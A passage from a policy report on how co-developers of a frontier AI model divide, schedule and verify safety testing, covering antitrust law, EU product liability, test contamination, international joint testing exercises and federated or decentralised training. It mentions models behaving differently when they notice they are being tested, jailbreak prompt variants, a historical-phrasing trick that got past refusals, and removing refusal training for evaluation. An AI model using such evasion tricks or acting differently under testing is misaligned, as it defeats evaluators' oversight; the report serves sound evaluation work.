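| Finished model: cyberattacks | West's red-teamers | Outside evaluator | North | All partners get the scores; named staff get the details |
| Finished model: loss of control and harmful manipulation | West's red-teamers | Outside evaluator | North | All partners |
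| Release candidate: refusals, filters and monitoring | West's red-teamers, excluding anyone who built them | Outside evaluator | West | All partners |
| Repeat tests after a late change | Whoever did the original test | Whoever checked the original test | North | Everyone who received the original result |
| Any test missing from this list | Whomever North appoints | Outside evaluator | North | All partners |

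As lead tester, North must make sure the testing in every row gets done, even where South or West is responsible for its quality. As the likely EU provider, it must also report to the AI Office. West checks South's checkpoint because it has the best testers and, as the next to receive the checkpoint, a good reason to look for faults. The arrangement depends heavily on the outside evaluator. If the partners can't afford one for every row, they should reserve it for the private dataset and the weapons evaluation.

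### What competition law allows

Co-developers are often competitors, and the law restricts what competitors may agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals that only fix prices or limit output. If a genuine joint project reasonably needs a restriction, courts instead weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

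North, South and West should therefore be able to agree that nobody will release the shared model until it has passed its tests, because this promise covers only their joint product and has an obvious purpose. An agreement not to launch their own separate models before October would be far riskier, because customers would lose the competition between those models. The partners can exchange test methods and results for the shared model, but should not discuss prices and launch plans for other products. If testing requires such information, each partner can give it separately to an outside evaluator.

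Rivals that don't share a model face more legal uncertainty when they test together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter joint safety testing even when it is demonstrably beneficial. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit such work on unreleased models. Such limits would affect the most useful tests, those whose results could still change the release. But antitrust may not be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models, since companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

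There is little official advice. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and they took comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

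The dispute has since moved to a more drastic kind of cooperation, a coordinated slowdown of AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers allege Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to such a slowdown, and that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For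 Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether safety coordination needs special protection or whether existing principles can identify genuine, narrowly tailored safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This argument is persuasive for co-developers because their testing agreement concerns one joint product. They can strengthen their position by recording the safety reason for each delay and ending the delay when the test is complete.

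EU competition law, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are indispensable and don't eliminate competition. Delaying a release to finish a test of the shared model fits these conditions much better than a general promise to slow down.

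### Why the contract does not bind the injured

If the model injures someone, North can't answer the claim by showing that the matrix assigned the testing to South, because the victim never signed the agreement. DESCA's limits on liability also apply only between the partners, according to its commentary.

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), makes this position stronger for victims in the EU. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect even without being at fault. Its recitals expressly include AI systems, whether a company supplies them on a device or through the cloud. The directive applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026 (after 9 December in the original text, which was corrected in May 2026).

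A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, courts can hold them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Whoever pays can seek repayment from the others (recourse) under national law. No contract can limit or exclude what a manufacturer owes the victim.

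North is plainly exposed to liability if it releases the model under its name. South and West helped develop the model, but a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. The Directive also makes component manufacturers liable, so a victim might reply that South supplied a defective component. South could then try to prove that the defect came from the model's overall design or North's instructions. Courts have not yet decided whether a checkpoint is a component. A partner that contributed only texts would have a better defence, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product.

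The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. A criminal's misuse of a defective model doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for the harm.

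Good testing records are valuable in such a case. The victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex for the victim to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. North could hardly use it if the partners had skipped a standard virology evaluation that would have found the problem.

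Victims can also sue under national rules on fault. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive on this subject. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, in a debate that also covers harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring liability rules back.

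### Dividing the damages

Suppose a defect in the shared model injures a group of people in the EU. A court holds all three partners liable and awards the victims €40 million, which they collect in full from North. The partners' agreement requires them to indemnify one another, meaning that each must reimburse the others for its share of such a loss. An arbitrator assigns half the responsibility to South, which left the virus data out of its records, and a quarter each to North and West. North can therefore claim €20 million from South and €10 million from West.

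A cap may prevent North from recovering it all. DESCA limits what a partner owes the others to once or twice its share of the project's costs, unless it acted wilfully or with gross negligence. Suppose South's share of the costs was €8 million and West's €12 million. DESCA's commentary describes the cap as a limit on contractual liability, so it is debatable whether it also applies to recourse under the Directive. If the partners have agreed that it does, the results are:

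| Situation | South pays (€ million) | West pays (€ million) | North bears (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap at once the cost share | 8 | 10 | 22 |
| Cap at twice the cost share | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Either cap, but South hid the data deliberately | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No cap, but South is bankrupt | 0 | 10 | 30 |

With the lower cap, North bears more than half of a loss for which it was a quarter responsible. North might therefore ask for an exception to the cap when a partner breaks a testing or reporting duty. South might refuse to join on those terms, since one mistake could then cost it more than twice its investment. They could compromise on a higher cap with compulsory insurance, which would also help if South went bankrupt. (Some legal systems would make North and West share a bankrupt partner's portion.)

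If South were a small software company, North might agree to give up its claim. The Directive recognises such a waiver when a manufacturer builds a small firm's software into its product. North would then bear €30 million, as it would if South were bankrupt, so it would have a strong reason to inspect South's work before using it.

In the United States, the outcome would depend largely on state law. Some states let victims collect everything from any liable defendant, while others limit each defendant to its own share, at least for some losses. California generally makes defendants at fault jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but liable only for their own shares of non-economic losses such as pain. Its courts have made an exception for companies in the chain that supplied a single defective product. If a state limited each partner to its share of the whole loss, victims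 in an equivalent $40 million case would have to collect $10 million from North, $20 million from South and $10 million from West. South's bankruptcy would then cost the victims $20 million, whereas in the EU example North bears the loss.

South could also rely on the American rule that limits the liability of component suppliers. It would argue that its checkpoint was harmless until West's post-training made the model better at following instructions. The victims would reply that South helped build the whole model. A court would want to know what South's checkpoint could do at the handover, and the best evidence would be the tests South ran at the time.

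## Running the tests across several organisations

Even after the agreement assigns every test to someone, two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores. To avoid this, the partners have to settle their methods early, test identical copies of the model and keep records that others can check.

### A schedule for the example project

Suppose North, South and West settle their plan on 1 March and want to release the model on 1 October. Each has 3,000 chips, with the same speed and utilisation as in the earlier compute estimate. North needs 47 days for its 6×10^24 FLOP, and South needs 24 days for its 3×10^24. West's share needs only 16 days of computing, but post-training goes in rounds and people study the results between them, so West gets six weeks.

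| Step | Who | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree threat scenarios, tests and pass marks | All partners, outside evaluator | 1 March–12 April | 6 weeks |
| Record data sources and filters; search the private dataset | All partners; South does the search | 16 March–12 April | 4 weeks |
| Pre-training, with a light test halfway | North | 13 April–29 May | 47 days |
| Light tests of North's checkpoint; handover | North; West checks | 30 May–3 June | 5 days |
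| Further pre-training | South | 4–27 June | 24 days |
| Light tests of South's checkpoint; handover | South; West checks | 28 June–2 July | 5 days |
| Post-training | West | 3 July–13 August | 6 weeks |
| Freeze the release candidate | North and West | 14–16 August | 3 days |
| Full tests | Outside evaluator, West's red-teamers | 17 August–13 September | 4 weeks |
| Repeat a sample | North, outside evaluator | 14–20 September | 1 week |
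| Hand over results and logs | Everyone who tested | 21–23 September | 3 days |
| Decide on release | All partners | 24–30 September | 1 week |

This schedule leaves no time for a failed test. If the partners decide on 24 September that West must retrain the model for two weeks, and then repeat every step from the freeze onwards, the release moves to late November. They can save some time by repeating only the tests that the change could affect, but they have to agree beforehand on who decides which tests those are.

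#### Before training

A threat scenario describes who might misuse the model, what skills and equipment they have, and what the model would have to contribute. For example, a biology graduate with no laboratory experience might want to grow a dangerous virus. Without a shared scenario, West might test whether the model knows facts about viruses, while South's virologists worry about whether it can explain why an experiment failed. North also needs the scenarios by 12 April for the framework it owes under the EU's Code of Practice.

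*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommends preregistration. Evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before they receive the model. The draft report would be especially useful to co-developers. With an empty results table in front of them, they would soon notice that North expects the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, while West expects the share solved within ten attempts.

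Testers usually tune their prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. They should tune on different questions from those they use for the final score, and NAAIMES counts mixing the two among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 2–5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 300 virology questions, the partners might use 5, 220 and 75. But a score near 50% on 75 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the partners would do better to write more questions or tune on fewer.

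Each partner also records where its data came from, when it collected the data, which filters it applied and what they removed. If South used another model to generate text, the record should name that model.

#### During training

The light tests are a few hundred questions that software can grade. A model that has only been through pre-training follows instructions badly, so testers show it worked examples and let it continue the pattern. A low score at this stage is weak evidence of safety, but a sudden rise is more informative. If the biology score jumps by 15 points between North's checkpoint and South's, the outside evaluator has six weeks to prepare harder tests before the full evaluation begins.

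The halfway test runs on a copy of the weights, so training can continue. At each handover, West reruns some of the questions on its own machines. If its scores differ from the sender's, one of them may have a damaged file or a different setting, which is easier to fix in June than in September.

#### Freezing the release candidate

Freezing means nobody changes the weights, the filters, the standing instructions given to the model or the software that runs it until the tests are over. North and West compute a checksum, a short code derived from the files. The code changes if even one weight changes, and every later result should include it.

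The same model can behave differently at different sites. NAAIMES warns that a model may run in a degraded state because someone has compressed the weights, the software has a bug or the conversation format is wrong. Each site should therefore run a small reference test first and compare scores. The answers needn't match word for word, because some variation persists even when temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is zero.

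#### Full tests, repeats and logs

The testers start with small runs to catch bugs, then run the full set. Afterwards North repeats a sample of the outside evaluator's weapons tests, and the evaluator repeats a sample of West's cyberattack tests.

The two teams learn more by comparing results on individual tasks than by comparing total scores. Suppose the evaluator repeats 50 of West's hacking challenges and gets a different result on nine. If West's model succeeded on all nine and the evaluator's copy failed them all, the teams should look for a difference in method, because the probability that chance alone would make all nine differences go the same way is only about 1 in 256.

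To find out why their results differ, evaluators need full logs of the prompts, the model's answers and actions, and the grader's decisions. An evaluator with a lower result could not explain the difference from a summary score of 46% alone. NAAIMES also wants evaluators to record the model version, the code version and the settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final.

### What testers need and why partners withhold it

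North, South and West will all hold the finished weights, so their own staff can train away the model's refusals for a test. The outside evaluator has no copy. If the partners don't want to give it one for fear of theft, they can let the evaluator's staff do this training on North's machines.

A version without refusal training saves the testers much of that work. West probably already has one as an intermediate checkpoint from its post-training. Partners are reluctant to share such a version because a thief could misuse it immediately, and perhaps because its scores will look alarming in a report. NAAIMES asks the evaluator to state whether the safeguards were on or off in the version it received, and to describe any attempts to get around them.

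Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers want to read it because it may show that the model misunderstood a task or recognised that it was being tested. NAAIMES notes that models may behave differently when they notice signs of testing, and that they can notice these signs without mentioning them. Developers often hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, partly because a competitor could train its own model on it. Co-developers have less reason to hide it from one another, since they are building the same model, though West might worry that South will use it to improve a separate product.

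Data records help testers decide what to look for, but they can reveal suppliers, customers or a breach of a licence. If the others can't inspect South's data at all, they need different methods, though South can usually still list the topics the data covers.

Testers also need enough chips to hold the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes of memory, too much for two chips with 80 gigabytes each. A partner with too few chips may compress the model to make it fit, and would then be testing a slightly different model from the one the public will use.

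The partners are most likely to cut the time for testing, because it comes last. If West's post-training runs two weeks over and the release date stays the same, the evaluator loses two of its four weeks. The partners could avoid this by agreeing that a delay in training postpones the release by the same number of days.

Large developers have recently promised outsiders more access. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo also reported doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results of such access useful. An evaluator given access to the weights in the last week of September would probably have too little time to find anything.

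### How test questions leak into training

Suppose West writes 200 virology questions, many of them based on published laboratory manuals, and South's private dataset contains the same manuals. Neither can check for overlap, because South hasn't seen the questions and West hasn't seen the data. The model then trains on passages that contain the answers, even though nobody has been careless.

Questions can also leak in other ways. South might buy a collection of forum posts that includes a public benchmark and its answers, or generate synthetic text with a model that has memorised a benchmark. West's testers might send their questions to a checkpoint on South's machines, where South stores them and later adds them to its training data. A rule against storing testers' prompts prevents this last kind of leak.

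On a capability test, a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This can cause a false alarm or give a partner an excuse to dismiss a real danger. Leaks into safeguard tests are worse because they make the model look safer than it is. The model may have learned to refuse the exact prompts in the test while still answering the same requests when they are worded differently.

#### Finding a leak

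Before training, West can have South search its data for copies of the test questions without showing South the questions. West turns every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in the questions into a hash, a code from which it is impractical to recover the words, and sends the hashes to South. South hashes its own data the same way and looks for matches. An overlap of 13 words rarely happens by accident, except in common phrases and quotations. The search misses translations and paraphrases. It also depends on South reporting the matches honestly, so it may be better to have an outside evaluator run it.

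Test writers can also put a canary, a unique random string, in every file that contains their questions. If the string turns up in South's dataset, the questions probably came with it. The questions may be there even if the string isn't, because someone may have copied them without it.

After training, the partners can compare the model's scores on the original questions with its scores on new ones that West wrote after South had finished collecting data. The new questions need to be equally difficult, and North's checkpoint offers a convenient check because it has never seen South's data. Suppose the results are:

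| Model | 200 original questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| North's checkpoint | 41% | 40% |
| Finished model | 68% | 51% |

North's checkpoint scores about the same on both sets of questions, but the finished model scores 17 points higher on the original set. The margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The partners should disregard the 68% score on the original set and use the 51% score on the other set, which is still 11 points above the checkpoint's score. The model may have improved at virology and also seen some of the answers.

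NAAIMES notes that even training on a benchmark's format can raise scores, and recommends keeping questions or answers private. Questions can also leak during post-training. If a red-teamer shows a trainer ten prompts that got past the model's refusals, and the trainer adds them to the next round of post-training, those prompts are no longer a fair test.

### What happened when organisations tested together

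The best public evidence on how testing methods affect results comes from the network behind the NAAIMES guidance. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, when its members renamed it and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

#### Three institutes and one model

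For its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had American, British and Singaporean teams test the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. The teams met weekly and recorded the settings and prompts they chose.

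| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts, yet their first results differed by 6.5 points, more than ten times the American team's reported margin of error. The three teams compared their code and logs and found that the difference came from how their software extracted answers and limited the length of the model's output. After corrections, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

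The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because of the teams' methods, not because of errors. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the others gave it basic instructions. If SQuAD2.0 measured a dangerous ability and the threshold for concern were 80, only the American team would have reported a danger. Partners who want to know the upper limit of an ability should use the method that produces the model's best performance, even if it takes longer.

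A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

#### Testing agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which covered AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The other institutes helped grade the results in the languages they knew.

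Two AI models graded the same tasks as the human graders. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, and both were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account. The human graders recognised this as malicious, but the AI graders classified it as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Co-developers should settle such cases before grading and have people check a sample of any automated grades.

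UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also summarises a separate set of cybersecurity tests, led by the UK. British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 119 hacking challenges from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time.

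Some changes to the test settings affected scores much more than others. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% when the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, but Model F was much less sensitive. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to Model E's success on Cybench, even though the model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. These results cover only two models, so co-developers can't assume that the same settings will matter for theirs. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few representative tasks before the full test.

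The number of attempts also changed what a score meant. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges in some attempts but not in others. A tester who counts a challenge as solved after one success in ten attempts will report a much higher score than a tester who reports the average success rate. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so partners who only want the average could save money by stopping after five.

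Faults in the test environment can make a model look safer than it is. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one challenge, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Faults can also increase token use. When the testers deliberately removed a tool for running Python programs but left it in the instructions, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The partners' testing budget needs some reserve for such faults.

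#### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

One of OpenAI's tests used 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations designed to get past a model's refusals. The Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. But when OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused, recommended lawful criteria, and passed. Opus 4 gave similar advice without explicitly refusing, and the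 automated grader marked this as a failure.

Another test replayed conversations in which human red-teamers had tricked particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, but OpenAI pointed out that they might have other weaknesses that these conversations didn't reveal. West would face the same problem if it tested the finished model only with prompts that had worked on North's checkpoint. OpenAI considered Anthropic's tests valuable because they covered some subjects that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing.

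OpenAI and Anthropic depended on goodwill for access to each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that, in the month the companies published their results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Partners who test through one another's interfaces should have a contractual right to continue until the tests are finished, even during a dispute.

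OpenAI and Anthropic considered a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that article, gives the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access through an interface to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they dropped the deal at the contract stage.

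None of these exercises involved organisations that had trained a model together. The institutes were studying methods and mostly didn't need to protect a product, while OpenAI and Anthropic were rivals with limited access. North, South and West have the finished weights and a shared interest in a correct result, so they should find it easier to trace a discrepancy, but unlike the institutes they also have a launch date.

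### When parts pass separately and fail together

Even accurate tests can mislead if each covers only one part of a system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* uses "cascade" for the process in which components pass their outputs to one another and their effects accumulate. One component may amplify, weaken or cancel another's effects.

The paper gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software then classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. The chatbot's model receives a crisis plan and writes a response that fits it. A passing complaint about stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended. A test of the model alone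 would have shown a sensible response to the information it received.

Safeguards can fail together in a similar way. Suppose West's refusals stop 98% of dangerous requests and South's input filter stops 95%. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous requests get past both. But if every request that gets past West's refusals also gets past South's filter, 2% get past both, twenty times as many. This might happen if both overlook harmful requests phrased as questions about the past, a trick that worked on several models in OpenAI's tests. Testing each safeguard separately would give 98% and 95% in either case, so the partners have to test them together.

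The paper is a conceptual argument about deployed systems. It includes no experiments, so it can't show how often cascades cause harm or how many of them ordinary tests miss. The paper accepts that thorough tests of the complete product can detect some harmful cascades, but argues that they often can't identify the cause. Detecting the danger matters most when deciding whether to release the product. The partners need to know the cause when they try to fix the problem or argue about who should pay.

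The checkpoints from a shared project can help developers find what caused a test score. Suppose the finished model scores 58% on a biology test. To see whether South's data and West's post-training reinforced each other, West could apply a shortened version of its post-training directly to North's checkpoint and test the resulting model.

| Model | Biology score |
|---|---|
| North's checkpoint | 22% |
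| North's checkpoint with South's training | 31% |
| North's checkpoint with West's post-training | 30% |
| All three together | 58% |

South's training by itself adds 9 points and West's adds 8, so one might expect 39% from the combination. The other 19 points appear only when the model has both. (Part of the gap could come from the shortened post-training, so West should also apply the short version to South's checkpoint.)

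### Signs that the process is failing

A missing or incorrect checksum is among the easiest warning signs to check. If West fixes a small fault on 25 August and some testers continue with the copy from 16 August, the final report will combine results for two different models. Model names alone don't prevent such mistakes. Seah and colleagues report that Model E became worse at higher temperatures, whereas UK AISI's summary of the same exercise attributes the decline to Model F. The detailed figures support Model E, so the labels in the summary are probably swapped. If the partners similarly confused South's checkpoint with the finished model, they could release one model based on the other's results.

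North should also worry if nobody has repeated a test, or if the partners have repeated only the tests with reassuring results. Perfect agreement can also be suspicious when the model's answers are partly random. If two teams each make 2,000 attempts and report the same number of successes on every test, one may have copied the other's figures.

A low score on a dangerous task deserves a closer look when the logs contain many missing files, failed connections or cut-off answers. A single good result also deserves a closer look if the partner's computing records suggest that it ran the test six times. If a partner sends only a summary and keeps promising the logs, North should treat the test as unfinished.

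Other signs appear before there are any results. The evaluator may still be waiting for the version without refusals a week after the full tests began, or the partners may have started removing tests from the plan because time is short. North can track this with a weekly count of the tests that have a result with the right checksum, complete logs and, where the plan requires it, a repeat. If the plan contains 40 tests and only 25 meet those conditions on 21 September, the partners aren't ready to decide on 24 September, even if all 25 results are good.

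## Testing when no partner sees all the data or holds the whole model

North, South and West all hold the finished weights, and North and West can see everything except South's dataset. Testers in other projects may have much less to work with. Every partner's data may be private, users may be able to leave out parts of the model, or strangers may do the training on machines the publisher has never seen.

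### Federated training

In federated training, data owners train a shared model without handing over their data. A coordinator sends each owner a copy of the model. Each owner trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update listing how much each weight changed. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version. If three owners' updates change a weight by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, the coordinator changes it by +0.1. The cycle may repeat thousands of times.

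The coordinator has the complete model after every round, so it can run capability tests, red-teaming and safeguard tests as usual. But it can't search the data for hazardous material or leaked test questions, so each owner has to do that alone.

Bad results are also harder to trace. In the running example, testers can compare North's checkpoint with South's because South's data arrived in one block. In federated training the datasets mix in every round, so there is no checkpoint from just before South's data went in. To find out whether South's data caused a high biology score, the partners would have to retrain the model without it, at least on a smaller scale.

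Developers have made limited use of federated training for language models. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, attribute this to the overhead of keeping the data owners synchronised and to a loss of model quality.

### Modular training and the 128 versions of FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, an alternative from the Allen Institute for AI, lets data owners train at different times. They all start from the same model, trained on public data. Each owner adds a new module to a copy of that model and trains the module on its private data. The public part stays frozen, so every module learns to work with the same public model. The owner also trains a short list of numbers for the router, the component that decides which modules process each piece of text. The coordinator then puts the modules side by side and stacks the lists into one router. Removing a module later also removes the influence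 of its data.

Shi and colleagues tried this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Across 31 tests of ability, the combined model did 41% better on average than the public model. On some benchmarks, no single module improved on the public model, but several modules together did. If one of those benchmarks had measured a dangerous ability, each owner could have tested its own module and truthfully reported no increase.

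Users can include or leave out each of the seven modules, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible models, including the public model with no modules. At €4 million for a full test, the price used in the earlier example, testing them all would cost €512 million. Suppose a light automated test costs €2,000. The partners could run it on all 128 models for €256,000 and save the full test for the complete model, any version they plan to offer as a product, and the few with the most worrying results on the light test.

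Testing only the complete model would not be enough, because a version with fewer modules may be more dangerous. For example, a router choosing among seven modules may send a virology question to the module trained on academic papers, while a router with fewer options may send it to one with more information about viruses. A user could also leave out the module that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Safety training therefore belongs in the public part, which every version contains.

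If the partners keep the model on their own servers and offer only five versions, they need to test only those five. If they publish all the modules, they have in effect released all 128 possible versions. An owner who later replaces one module changes 64 versions, because each module appears in half of them.

With 20 modules there would be 1,048,576 versions, too many even for the light test. The partners could instead test the public model, each module added to it alone, every pair of modules, the complete model, and the complete model with each module removed in turn. That makes 232 versions. Testing these would reveal a danger that two modules create together, but could miss one that needs three modules and disappears when most of the others are present.

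Modules also offer a safeguard that ordinary training lacks. Shi and colleagues suggest switching on a module trained on toxic text for research on detecting toxicity and switching it off for the general public. South's virus data could likewise go into a module that only approved laboratories receive. No prompt could then extract that module's knowledge from the public version, but testers should still check how much virology the model learned from public sources.

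The method also gives testers some indirect evidence about private data. To improve the router, an owner can use software to pick out the public documents that most resemble its private ones, and an evaluator can read those public documents. If many of the ones picked for South were about growing viruses, the evaluator would know what to test for. But if only a small part of South's dataset were hazardous, the selection might include nothing similar to it.

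### Training on other people's machines

In decentralised training, volunteers or firms connect their computers over the internet. The 2025 survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* distinguishes these community-driven projects from training that one organisation spreads over its own machines, where a single developer still controls everything.

Ordinary training exchanges too much data to be practical over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a simple version of internet training would take 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters. Projects therefore let each contributor train alone for a while and then exchange compressed updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. This resembles federated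 training, except that the organisers choose the data and the contributors mainly supply chips.

Prime Intellect ran an early project of this kind, INTELLECT-1, with machines on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Nous Research trained a model named Consilience on its Psyche network. For *Orion-100B*, Cruz and the company Macrocosmos split a model across rented chips in five American data centres. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which contributors trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer hardware. The FLOP figures below are estimates from the formula *C* ≈ 6*PD*.

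| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Contributors | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 30 compute providers | Prime Intellect |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved providers only | Nous Research |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | At least 70, open to anyone | Covenant AI |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | 48 rented chips | Macrocosmos |
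| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 machines, open to anyone with adequate equipment | Pluralis |

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table, but Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money. 0G, a competitor, advertises 107 billion parameters for its training system. Covenant-72B used by far the most computation of the 2026 runs, about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. California's threshold applies per person, so each contributor is even further from it.

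That could change, because the community behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter model in April 2026, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on BlockEden.xyz's company blog. If such a model used all its parameters on every token, its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

#### Which tests the publishers reported

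The published evaluations mostly measure ability. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B on general knowledge and reasoning, and a fine-tuned chat version also on mathematics and following instructions. They report no tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Outsiders could run such tests only after Covenant AI released the weights, including intermediate checkpoints. For Orion-100B, Cruz reports speed and stability, which is reasonable for a demonstration that never produced a useful model.

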